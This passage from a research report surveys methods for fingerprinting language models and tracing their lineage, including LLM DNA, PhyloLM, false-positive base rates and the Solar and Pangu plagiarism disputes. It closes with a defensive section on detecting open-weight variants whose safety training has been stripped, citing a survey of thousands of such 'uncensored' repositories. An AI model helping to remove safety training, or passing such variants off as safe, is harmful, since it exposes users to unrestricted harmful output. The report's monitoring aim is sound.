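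They also built a map from the difference log p(y|x) − log p(y), which measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the response. This removes some of a model's general preference for certain wording and may help identify fine-tuning data. After SmolLM2, a small model, was fine-tuned on the Tulu 3 dataset, the average difference rose by 34 nats on Tulu 3 examples and fell by 4 nats on examples from another dataset. Three other pairs of models showed a weaker version of this pattern, with a more positive change on the training dataset than on the other one.

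### Coordinates from written replies

All these maps need the probability that a model gives to a text someone else wrote. Many commercial services don't provide it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, instead calculate coordinates from a model's own replies, in four steps:

1. They send the model 600 questions or unfinished passages, 100 from each of six public test sets.
2. A separate embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers. Replies with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they use different words, such as "holiday" and "vacation".
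3. They join the 600 lists end to end. With 4,096 numbers per reply, the result has about 2.5 million numbers.
4. They multiply this long list by a fixed matrix of random numbers, which reduces it to 128 numbers. These are the model's "DNA".

Each of the 128 numbers is a randomly weighted sum of all 2.5 million. Random sums preserve distances quite well. With 128 of them, the typical error in the distance between two models is about 6%.

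The paper includes a theorem about the existence of such coordinates. Let d(f, g) be the difference between the outputs of models f and g, averaged over all possible inputs up to some length. For any finite set of K models and any constants 0 < c₁ < c₂, there are short lists τ such that every pair satisfies

c₁ d(f, g) ≤ ‖τ_f − τ_g‖ ≤ c₂ d(f, g).

Two models therefore get similar coordinates if and only if they behave similarly. The number of coordinates needed grows only with the logarithm of K, but it rises steeply if c₁ and c₂ are close together.

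The theorem follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which applies to any finite set of points, so it doesn't depend on anything special about language models. Despite the name "DNA", it doesn't guarantee that two models with similar coordinates share an ancestor, or that a fine-tuned model stays close to its parent. Wu and colleagues do prove an "inheritance" property, but only for descendants whose behaviour has changed by less than a set amount.

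The theorem also covers all possible inputs, while the experiments use 600. Two models that differ only in how they answer requests for weapons instructions could receive the same coordinates if all the inputs are general-knowledge questions. Wu and colleagues chose 128 coordinates because accuracy stopped improving at around that number in their experiments. A standard form of the lemma requires about 1,300 to guarantee that all squared distances among 305 models stay within 20% of their true values.

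### How well LLM DNA detects related models

Wu and colleagues calculated coordinates for 305 models from 153 organisations. Hugging Face's records listed 83 related pairs among these models, and the researchers added 83 random pairs, which they treated as unrelated. They trained a classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest, repeating the experiment five times.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
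|---|---|---|
| LLM DNA, best embedding model (BGE) | 0.934 | 0.992 |
| LLM DNA, default embedding model | 0.919 | 0.979 |
| PhyloLM | 0.742 | 0.788 |
| Guessing that models from the same organisation are related | 0.593 | 0.606 |

Each test set had only about 33 pairs, so a single mistake changes the accuracy by three percentage points. Half the pairs were related, a far higher share than on a real platform, so the precision would be lower there. Random pairs are also easy to reject, because they usually come from different developers and differ in many ways. On models with the same Qwen tokenizer, the AUC for the BGE version fell to 0.944, and PhyloLM scored 0.760.

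The classifier's errors suggest that it partly detects similarity between models in the same family. Wu and colleagues list 15 pairs that it classified as related but that aren't linked in Hugging Face's records, and they present these as missing relationships. Most combine Qwen models of different sizes or generations, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. Neither model can simply be a fine-tuned copy of the other, though they may share training data or methods. The list also pairs a small Qwen3 derivative with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and a Falcon model with a Qwen programming model, which look more like false positives than real relationships.

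The coordinates depend somewhat on the questions. The distances between models measured with two separate sets of questions had a correlation of 0.78. The questions don't need to be meaningful, though, since prompts of 100 random words gave an AUC of 0.987, slightly above the default version's score on ordinary questions.

Another experiment fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on different amounts of mathematics data. Its coordinates moved by 0.69 after training on ten examples and by only 0.80 after training on 10,000. Much of the first shift may be noise, because the models' words were sampled partly at random, so two runs of the same model would give different coordinates. A monitor should measure that variation before treating a small shift as evidence of tampering.

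### Genetic distances between models

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) borrows its distance measure from population genetics. Geneticists compare populations by how often different variants of a gene, called alleles, occur in each. PhyloLM treats models as populations, prompts as genes, and possible next tokens as alleles.

The method gives each model 128 unfinished pieces of mathematics or computer code and samples the next token 32 times for each. If P₁(a|g) is the share of samples in which the first model continues prompt g with token a, the similarity of two models is

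S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²),

where the sums run over all prompts and tokens. The distance is D = −log S, so models with identical shares are at distance 0.

Suppose there is only one prompt, and the first model continues it with "the" in 24 of 32 samples and "a" in the other 8, while the second does the reverse. The top of the fraction is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, and the bottom is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so the similarity is 0.6 and the distance is 0.51.

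Models' tokenizers often divide words differently, so one model may produce "Biden" as a single token while another produces "Bi" and then "den". When the tokenizers differ, PhyloLM compares the first four characters of each model's continuation. This makes the comparison possible but discards most of what the models would have written, which may explain why LLM DNA did better on mixed sets of models.

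The test requires 4,096 short queries per model. Yax and colleagues applied it to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. They analysed chat services separately, because chat templates change the prompts.

### Turning distances into a family tree

Yax and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both use neighbour joining, a method from biology, to turn distances into a tree. It starts with every model separate and repeatedly joins two of them at a new branching point. Joining the closest pair each time would go wrong if some models had changed much more than others. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to scientific AI models, describes a criterion that corrects for this. With M models, the algorithm joins the pair with the lowest value of

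Q(i, j) = (M − 2) D(i, j) − Σₖ D(i, k) − Σₖ D(j, k).

The last two terms favour models that are far from everything else. In an invented example, models A and B come from one base model, and C and D come from another. A and C have changed little from their base models, while B and D have changed a lot.

| Pair | Distance | Q |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | −28 |
| C and D | 6 | −28 |
| A and C | 3 | −26 |
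| A and D | 7 | −26 |
| B and C | 7 | −26 |
| B and D | 11 | −26 |

A and C are the closest pair, but the criterion correctly favours A with B and C with D. If the algorithm joins A and B first, it gives A a branch of length

½ × [D(A, B) + (Σₖ D(A, k) − Σₖ D(B, k)) / (M − 2)] = ½ × [6 + (16 − 24)/2] = 1,

and B gets the remaining 5. The new branching point u then replaces both models. Its distance from C is ½ × [D(A, C) + D(B, C) − D(A, B)] = 2. The algorithm repeats these steps until it has connected everything.

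Yax and colleagues checked the method on five Mistral derivatives with a documented history and recovered the correct branching pattern. This is a modest test, because five models can form only 15 unrooted trees. In the larger collection, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear groups. Pythia, OPT and Falcon were more mixed, which the researchers link to similar training text from the web.

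Neighbour joining suits biology better than AI models because it places everything it compares at the tip of a branch. Biologists usually compare living species whose common ancestors are extinct. But Mistral 7B is still available alongside its descendants OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr, so the correct tree would have Mistral 7B at a branching point. With perfect distances, neighbour joining would give a parent model a branch of length zero, but errors in the distances hide this. Like MoTHer, neighbour joining can't represent a merge.

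The resulting trees have no root, so they don't show the direction of descent. When Yax and colleagues added a root to the Mistral tree, its position was right in the version based on mathematics prompts but wrong in the version based on code. Wu and colleagues put the root at the midpoint of the longest path in their tree. That choice makes sense if all lineages change at similar speeds, yet they also conclude from the tree that Qwen and Gemma have changed faster than Llama. Their tree runs broadly from older models to newer ones, but this doesn't show that later models inherited weights from earlier ones, because the order may reflect changes in behaviour across the whole industry.

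*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses log-likelihoods to recover the direction of descent as well. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probabilities it gives to correct answers for that task, and its descendants keep part of the gain. Suppose model A is better than the base model at legal questions, while model B is better at both legal and medical ones. The likely order is base, A, B, because each step then adds one skill. The paper's method, TRACE-Edge, uses this kind of evidence to score every possible parent-to-child link, then finds the tree with the highest total score.

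TRACE-Edge identified the correct parent for 74% of models when it could use the actual fine-tuning examples, compared with 12.5% to 17% for random guessing. The researchers tested it on 25 family trees they had made themselves, most with seven models. The method requires the examiner to know every task used for fine-tuning and to have every model in the family. A company auditing a contractor's work could meet these conditions, but nobody could meet them for Hugging Face as a whole.

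### One-word answers from 165 services

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, mapped hosted models with even less information. In July 2026, he asked 165 models ten kinds of question in four languages, including requests for a random number, a favourite colour, an animal and the result of a coin flip. Most models answered each version 30 times. Collecting all the answers cost $34.44, or $0.21 per model.

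Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their preferences differ. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner compares two models' answers p and q to a question by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m),

where m is the average of the two distributions. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for models that never give the same answer. If one model always answers 42 and the other divides its answers equally between 42 and 37, the divergence is 0.31. The distance between two models is the average over all 40 versions of the questions.

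For 59.5% of 163 models, the nearest neighbour belonged to the same documented family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. The share was 83% for GLM models and 81% for Mistral models, but only 58% for Llama models and 55% for Gemini models.

Bruckner also tried to recover whole families by grouping the models into 19 clusters, one for each family label. He compared the clusters with the family labels using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely two groupings match on which pairs of models belong together. The clusters scored 0.023, on a scale where identical groupings score 1 and chance agreement scores about 0.

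The two results are compatible. If a family of six models forms three close pairs in different parts of the map, every model's nearest neighbour is a relative, but no compact cluster contains the whole family. Bruckner partly blames the low score on an "other" category of 17 unrelated models and on families with a single member. These two groups make up only about an eighth of the models, so the clustering must also have split or mixed the main families. An examiner can use such a map to suggest a model's closest relatives but can't assume that its large clusters are families.

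Further training can also hide a model's origin. A version of Nvidia's Nemotron, which descends from Llama 3.3, landed closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. In other cases, the map showed connections that weren't clear from a service's name. Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek base, landed next to three DeepSeek models. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 away from an open-weight Qwen3 model, about the typical distance between two halves of the same model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and doesn't accuse Writer of misrepresentation.

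The company that runs a model can affect its position too. The typical distance between copies of the same model at different providers was 0.227, compared with 0.463 between different models. But in 10 of 34 comparisons, the copies were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Some providers may have quantised or updated the model, so a monitor should record the provider as well as the model's name.

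### Why the pictures are less reliable than the distances

Published maps usually show models as coloured dots on a flat page, which can't preserve all the distances between them. Three models that are equally far apart form a triangle, but four need a third dimension. The log-likelihood map needs 42 dimensions to capture 90% of its variation.

Many of the pictures use t-SNE, a method designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close on the page. It gives much less weight to large distances, so the size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters can be misleading. Kishino and colleagues found that a model's path during training could appear to jump suddenly in a two-dimensional picture. A three-dimensional version reduced the problem.

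The layout can also change when the models themselves have not. Adding models changes the set of neighbours that t-SNE arranges, so existing dots may move. Repeated runs on the same models can also rotate or shift the map. Oyama and colleagues had to align 100 versions of their map before comparing them, and they drew ellipses to show how much each model's position varied.

Wu and colleagues use a t-SNE plot to suggest which version of Llama was the base of Microsoft's Orca 2, because Orca 2 appears among Llama chat models. This is weak evidence, since training any model to hold conversations might move it towards other chat models. An examiner should calculate the distances to several possible bases before t-SNE is applied, then test the best candidates by comparing weights.

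### Choosing between the maps

Some maps are easier to add models to than others. On the log-likelihood map, a new model changes the column averages, which shifts every existing point by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged. LLM DNA leaves existing coordinates unchanged. PhyloLM keeps the existing distances, but a new model may change the shape of the tree.

EmbedLLM, which Zhuang and colleagues published in 2025, produces a less stable map. It learns coordinates for a fixed set of models while learning to predict which of them will answer a question correctly. As Wu and colleagues point out, adding a model requires more training, which can move all the others. Someone monitoring a model would then struggle to tell whether the model or the map had changed. EmbedLLM was designed for routing, which means sending each question to a suitable model. The models it chose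 answered correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 67.2% when Wu and colleagues used LLM DNA coordinates instead, and 60.7% when every question went to the single best model.

| Map | Access the examiner needs | Measurement per model | Effect of adding a model | Evidence about lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood map | probabilities for supplied texts | 10 minutes on one card for 7 billion weights; about 2 with selected texts | distances stay the same | close relatives often nearby; no score for whole families |
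| LLM DNA | written replies | 600 replies, plus embedding | coordinates stay the same | AUC 0.979 to 0.992 on small tests of pairs |
| PhyloLM | next tokens or short continuations | 4,096 short queries | distances stay the same; the tree may change | AUC 0.788 in the same tests; correct tree for five models |
| EmbedLLM | records of right and wrong answers | answers to a shared set of questions | retraining can move every model | designed for routing |
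| One-word answers | written replies | $0.21 on average | distances stay the same | 59.5% nearest-family matches; almost no recovery of whole families |

For models that anyone can download, the log-likelihood map is the best starting point because its distances have a clear meaning and the computation it needs is predictable. Adding prompts and responses would make it more relevant to chat models. For services that return only text, LLM DNA has the strongest results on pairs of models, while one-word questions are cheap enough to repeat every week. The LLM DNA questions, like TrFP's prompts, are best kept secret, and Wu and colleagues also suggest replacing them when needed.

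## How far can a reported match be trusted?

On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage, another Korean company, of passing off a Chinese model as its own. Upstage had developed Solar Open 100B, a language model with 100 billion weights, for a government programme that excluded derivatives of foreign models. Ko claimed that Solar was derived from Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. His main evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two models' LayerNorm weights, a small group of weights that rescale the activations in each layer. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* gives the figure as 96.8%.

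Upstage responded the next day at a public session in Seoul. According to Digital Today, its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government, while about 2,000 watched online. Kim called the similarity a statistical illusion, because LayerNorm weights look alike in most language models. On 3 January Ko apologised and said he had wanted to raise the matter quickly, before checking it further.

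Kim also said that the disputed weights made up only 0.0004% of Solar and that the other 99.9996% was completely different. The small share weakens the accusation, but it isn't evidence about the remaining weights, which the LayerNorm comparison didn't cover. The claim that unrelated models have similar LayerNorm weights is easier to test, and Sionic AI tested it in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, a reanalysis of its own evidence.

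### Why unrelated LayerNorm weights look alike

Each LayerNorm step in Solar and GLM has 4,096 weights, one for each coordinate of the activations. These weights start at 1 and mostly stay positive during training, so two sets of them have a high cosine similarity even if their patterns are unrelated. Unrelated weight matrices, by contrast, have a cosine similarity near 0 because their numbers are centred on zero.

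Suppose one model's LayerNorm weights are (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) and another's are (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98. Subtracting each list's average leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Cosine similarity after this centring is the Pearson correlation, which measures only whether the two lists rise and fall together.

A short formula shows how much of the original score comes from the averages. Let v be a list's standard deviation divided by its mean. If two lists have unrelated patterns, their cosine similarity is

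1/√((1 + v₁²)(1 + v₂²)).

Lists whose values vary by 10% of their mean get a score of 0.99, and lists whose values vary by 23% get 0.95. Scores like Ko's can therefore arise without any shared ancestry.

Sionic AI compared Solar and GLM with INTELLECT-3, a fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and with Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated Microsoft model that also has 4,096 weights per LayerNorm step.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
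|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | base and derivative | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and Solar | unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The figures for Phi appear to come from the best-matching layer in each comparison, while those for Solar and GLM are averages. At their best-matching layers, Solar and GLM scored 0.99 and 0.02, the same as the unrelated pairs.

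Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. In a fine-tuned copy, each layer should be most similar to its counterpart in the original model. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for matching layers and 0.940 for all other combinations. The correlations were 0.013 and 0.011, respectively. Neither difference suggests a layer-by-layer relationship.

These results remove the evidence for the accusation, but they don't prove that Solar is independent. Sionic AI itself concludes that LayerNorm weights are not enough to decide the question. The only confirmed derivative in its analysis had been changed lightly, and much heavier training might lower the correlation.

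### Similar scores with different outcomes

Soon afterwards, another high cosine similarity did result from copying. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026) reports that Naver Cloud, another company in the programme, acknowledged using the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL 32B, including its weights. A vision encoder converts images into activations that a language model can process. The cosine similarity between the two encoders was 99.5%. Naver said it had comparable technology but chose Qwen's for compatibility.

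The score is stronger evidence here because most of an encoder's weights are in ordinary matrices, where unrelated models would score near 0. Naver's acknowledgement then confirmed the match. The match covers only the encoder, so it doesn't show where the rest of Naver's model came from.

Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is harder to judge. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had made it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", which turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, a larger network that uses only some of its parts for each token. They calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices at every layer, then compared how these values changed from layer to layer in the two models. The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most correlations among the twelve models in their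 comparison were between 0.3 and 0.7.

Huawei denied the claim. The repository containing the analysis then went offline, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that no neutral party could rerun it during the dispute.

Yoon and colleagues had some good evidence that their method works, since it gave nearly identical curves for several known derivatives, including a Qwen mixture of experts that its developer had upcycled from a smaller model. But correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, even though many of those models differ in size and so probably started from separate random weights. A shared training recipe might therefore produce a score close to Pangu's. The Trace score, which also measures the size of the weights layer by layer, has the same weakness.

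The twelve models form only 66 pairs, too few to show how often an unrelated pair would reach 0.927. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so each curve has fewer independent observations than layers, and ordinary p-values will make the match look too certain. The result justifies further investigation, but it doesn't establish that Huawei copied Qwen. Using the independence tests of Zhu and colleagues to compare the models' individual weights would provide much stronger evidence.

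A model's origin sometimes becomes known without fingerprinting. A leaked model identifier revealed that the coding company Cursor had built its model Composer 2 on Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Such an identifier is easy to interpret, but a monitor can't rely on one leaking.

### False matches when related pairs are rare

A method that does well in a test can still produce mostly false matches on a real platform. LLM DNA, for example, compares models by their written replies. In the main experiment by Wu and colleagues, the version using the BGE embedding model had a precision of 0.905 and a recall of 0.982, but half of the test pairs were related.

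With 1,000 related and 1,000 unrelated pairs, a recall of 0.982 means 982 correct matches. If these make up 90.5% of all matches, about 103 unrelated pairs were also matched, so the false-positive rate is about 10%.

Now suppose that only one pair in 1,000 is related. Among 100,000 pairs, the method would find 98 of the 100 related ones and wrongly flag about 10,300 others. Fewer than 1% of its matches would be correct. In general, if π is the share of pairs that are related, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

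precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The next table applies this formula with the same recall of 0.982.

| Share of pairs that are related | Precision at 10.3% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 9% | 50% |

The 10% estimate is uncertain because each of the five test sets had only about 17 unrelated pairs, so a 10% rate corresponds to fewer than two errors per set. A stricter threshold would reduce the rate, but tests this small can't show by how much. If the true false-positive rate is F, the chance of seeing no false matches among n independent unrelated pairs is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is 5% when n is about 3/F. Even a perfect result on all 83 unrelated pairs would therefore be compatible with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such pairs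 with no errors.

Smaller tests can be almost uninformative. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) studied whether the token counts that hosted services report can identify related models. Its final test made no false matches, but it included only two unrelated pairs, so the result is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 78%. The paper warns against reading much into the perfect score. Half of the planned comparisons also produced no valid result, and leaving them out would have made the method look more useful than it was.

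A platform would have to make far more comparisons than any of these tests did. Checking 100,000 uploads against 1,000 base models takes 100 million comparisons, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 100,000 false matches. If every upload had exactly one true base on the list and the test found them all, about half of the reported matches would be wrong. For 99% of matches to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate would require testing about 300,000 unrelated pairs without a false match.

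If the error rate stayed the same, comparing each upload with only ten plausible bases would cut the comparisons to one million and the false matches to about 1,000. But the rate might rise, because the remaining candidates would be the ones most similar to the upload.

False alarms also matter when an examiner tests only one claim about each service. Bruckner used one-word answers to check whether a service runs the model it names. At the threshold where the test wrongly fails true claims and wrongly passes false ones at the same rate, that rate was 7.3% with all 40 versions of the questions and just under 11% with eight. If 100 services honestly named their models, the full test would wrongly fail about seven.

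### What a shared benchmark found

Developers of a fingerprint usually choose which models to test it on, so published results are hard to compare. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fingerprinting for copyright audits, tested eight methods on a shared benchmark called LeaFBench. The benchmark contains 149 versions of models from seven families. Some are fine-tuned, quantised or merged, while others differ only in their hidden instructions, sampling settings or access to documents. The survey compared each version with 13 possible source models, making 1,937 pairs.

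The last column of the table shows what share of related pairs each method found when its threshold allowed 1% of unrelated pairs through.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Accuracy | Related pairs found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF (Yoon and colleagues' method) | spread of attention weights | 0.995 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| HuRef | products of weight matrices | 0.994 | 99.2% | 94.3% |
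| REEF | activations | 0.896 | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| Gradient | how the model's training signal responds to small disturbances | 0.798 | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| MET | distribution of replies | 0.654 | 89.2% | 35.6% |
| SEF | average meaning of replies | 0.581 | 87.9% | 28.2% |
| LLMmap | replies to fixed queries | 0.632 | 84.4% | 25.3% |
| TRAP | replies to specially optimised prompts | 0.712 | 82.0% | 22.7% |

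Accuracy is a poor guide to performance here because only about one pair in seven is related, so calling every pair unrelated would be roughly 86% accurate. REEF and MET were equally accurate, but REEF found far more related pairs at the 1% limit. AUC can also mislead. TRAP had the highest AUC of the four methods that use only replies, but it found the fewest related pairs at the 1% limit.

The method behind the Pangu accusation ranked first on the benchmark, which makes the accusation more credible. But the benchmark is easier for methods that read weights than its size suggests. Of its 149 versions, 84 are seven instruction-tuned models, each run in twelve ways with its weights unchanged, so these methods were effectively tested on seven files twelve times each. They also did very well when the weights were changed, with AUCs of at least 0.98 for every type of change, but there were only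 65 distinct sets of weights.

PDF and HuRef also had a perfect AUC for distilled models, but this doesn't mean they can identify a teacher, because the researchers counted the student's base model, not its teacher, as the source.

Methods that use only replies had particular trouble when the source was a base model without instruction training. LLMmap's AUC was 0.257 for the base version of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.810 for the instruction-tuned version. Shao and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models are easier to recognise because they reply more consistently. All of these methods date from 2025 or earlier. Stemma did far better at the same 1% limit, but its developers, Zhang and colleagues, designed the test. They chose that strict limit because a false claim can have serious legal and reputational consequences.

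A threshold that gives 1% false positives on one collection of models may give a very different rate on another. Tang and colleagues found that REEF flagged every unrelated pair at a fixed threshold of 0.5, whereas Shao and colleagues measured REEF's performance at the threshold that gave 1% false positives. An examiner therefore has to check the threshold on models like the ones under investigation. Results also may not carry over to new kinds of model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that white-box fingerprints designed for language models are much less reliable for models that also process other data, such as images.

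Deliberate concealment lowers detection rates, so failing to find a match doesn't prove that a model is independent.

### Controls, probabilities and "don't know"

The Solar dispute might never have started if Ko had first compared LayerNorm weights in a few unrelated models. Good controls are unrelated models that otherwise resemble the suspected pair as closely as possible. Phi was a useful control for Solar because it is also a mixture of experts with the same number of LayerNorm weights per step. For Pangu, the best controls would be models with similar training recipes but different random starting weights.

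Bin Adil and Aamir built such comparisons into modelDNA, a tool that checks models on Hugging Face against 37 base models. For a seven-billion-weight model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It always samples the same positions in each matrix, so any two models of the same shape can be compared. It then combines four kinds of evidence from the weights to estimate the probability that a model descends from a given base model, and shows typical scores for unrelated pairs beside the result.

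The tool reports a match only at a probability of 0.90 or higher and labels results between 0.50 and 0.90 as suggestive but inconclusive. If it can't calculate one kind of evidence, it fills in the average for unrelated pairs, so that a gap in the data doesn't look like a match.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 13 derivatives whose parents the publishing organisations had documented. They did not use Hugging Face's parent labels because modelDNA is meant to check those labels. The tool identified every parent and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest score for a related pair was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. They acknowledge that the test is small, and its results are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 2.8%. They also calibrated the tool's probabilities on artificial models, so a reported 95% may not mean that 95 out of 100 such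 matches are correct.

modelDNA also returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, an older model that Upstage made by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Bin Adil and Aamir regard this as correct behaviour because the tool also reports that the layer counts differ. A user who saw only the verdict could still mistake it for evidence that the model was developed independently, so "unable to compare" would be clearer.

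For screening a whole platform, p-values derived from theory have a large advantage over those estimated from a background sample. With 100 million comparisons, keeping the chance of any false match below 5% requires each match to have a p-value below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An examiner who ranks a suspected pair among 107 unrelated ones can't get a p-value below 1/108, and would need about two billion unrelated pairs to reach that threshold. Zhu and colleagues' weight test needs no background sample, and its p-values for most related pairs were far below the threshold. A monitor could therefore require that test before reporting a match.

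### Returning a set of possible parents

Testing a model against each candidate parent separately can produce a false match when none of them is its parent. With 50 candidates and a 1% false-positive rate for each independent test, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If a model has several ancestors on the list, choosing only the best match will miss the others.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, address both problems by testing the candidates together and returning a set of possible ancestors, which may be empty. For each prompt, they measure the distance between the suspect's answer and each candidate's answer. The procedure then has four steps:

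1. Find the candidate whose distance is furthest below the average for all candidates, allowing for variation between prompts.
2. Shuffle the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which some candidate stands out at least as much as the real one.
3. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, move that candidate into the set and repeat the test on those that remain.
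4. Stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

The main theorem shows that, as the number of prompts grows, the set contains every true ancestor with at least 95% probability. It doesn't limit how many unrelated models the set contains, so a set of every candidate would also satisfy it. A second theorem shows that the procedure eventually finds exactly the right set, but only if every true ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated candidate.

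That condition can fail when an unrelated candidate has similar training data. The test also assumes that once the ancestors are removed, the remaining candidates are all equally similar to the suspect. But unrelated models often resemble it to different degrees, so with enough prompts the procedure could add some of them to the set.

The sets were nevertheless small in the experiments. Qiu and colleagues used 455 models from Hugging Face with up to three billion weights, and gave each model 100,000 prompts. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set included both ancestors 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. However, they chose the unrelated candidates at random, and a monitor would often need to distinguish the true parent from its close relatives.

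They also compared their method with existing ones that test each candidate parent separately. With 50 candidates, one of these methods, REEF, appears to have correctly reported no match for only about one in ten models that had no parent on the list, because one false match was enough to make a model look like a derivative.

Qiu and colleagues suggest using the first p-value as a "non-infringement score" to defend a developer against a false accusation. The score averaged above 0.85 when no ancestor was on the list and was close to zero when one was. But it isn't the probability that a model is independent. An exactly calibrated p-value would average 0.5 for models with no ancestor on the list, and even a score of 1 is no evidence against a parent that the examiner left off the list.

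An incomplete list of candidates can cause similar errors with merged models. ModelDNA subtracts a shared base from the merged model and from each candidate, then estimates how much each candidate contributed by finding the mixture of their changes that best reproduces the merged model's changes. ModelDNA's estimates for Monarch-7B, a merge of three models, were within 0.011 of the published proportions.

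Bin Adil and Aamir analysed a descendant of Monarch-7B. When Monarch-7B was among the candidates, the tool correctly assigned it all the weight. Without Monarch-7B on the list, the tool assigned 44% to one of the descendant's grandparents. It didn't classify the result as a merge, but anyone who looked only at the percentages could have mistaken them for the proportions in which models had been merged.

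The right balance between false matches and missed ones depends on the purpose. If a base model has a dangerous flaw, a monitor warning users of its descendants can accept some unrelated models on the list, because missing a real descendant could be worse. A set likely to contain all the true ancestors suits this purpose. A public accusation of copying needs a much stricter standard, and Bin Adil and Aamir deliberately accept more missed matches to reduce false accusations.

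### Training records

Training records can provide evidence that a comparison of two finished models can't. A model trained from scratch performs very poorly in its first checkpoints, while a derivative starts with its parent's abilities. Examiners can therefore test whether the earliest checkpoint resembles the alleged parent, and whether the training logs account for how later checkpoints developed from it.

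Logs are easier to falsify than a long series of checkpoints, because the checkpoints must be consistent with one another and with the released model. Examiners also need copies of the files to run their own tests. A livestreamed presentation like Upstage's lets experts ask questions, but they still have to trust the company's choice of what to show.

Upstage had a strong reason to open its records quickly, since the government was about to eliminate one of the programme's five teams. Most people who upload models to Hugging Face are under no comparable pressure, and many have probably kept no checkpoints to show. Yoo (2026) notes in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the Upstage dispute did not settle how to manage scrutiny of national AI projects.

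## Can comparison find variants whose safety training has been removed?

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of its safety training by training the model further or editing the weights directly. Many people who do this advertise it, so comparing models would mainly help find unlabeled variants. The most promising approach is to identify the parent model an upload was derived from, then check whether the upload answers harmful requests that the parent refuses. Researchers have tested each step separately, on a few hundred models at most, but apparently no one has published a test of the two together.

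### What a keyword search finds

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs surveyed the labelled variants on Hugging Face. It searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and added everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This gave 17,727 repositories, dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 then rejected 30% of them as irrelevant and classified the rest as 3,471 original variants, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

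Each original therefore had about 2.4 copies on average, most of them quantised to run on ordinary computers. The number varied widely, and one producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, one of them almost incidentally while converting more than 26,000 models of every kind. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them had published only one. Output rose from about 89 to about 338 originals a month after an automated tool appeared in November 2025.

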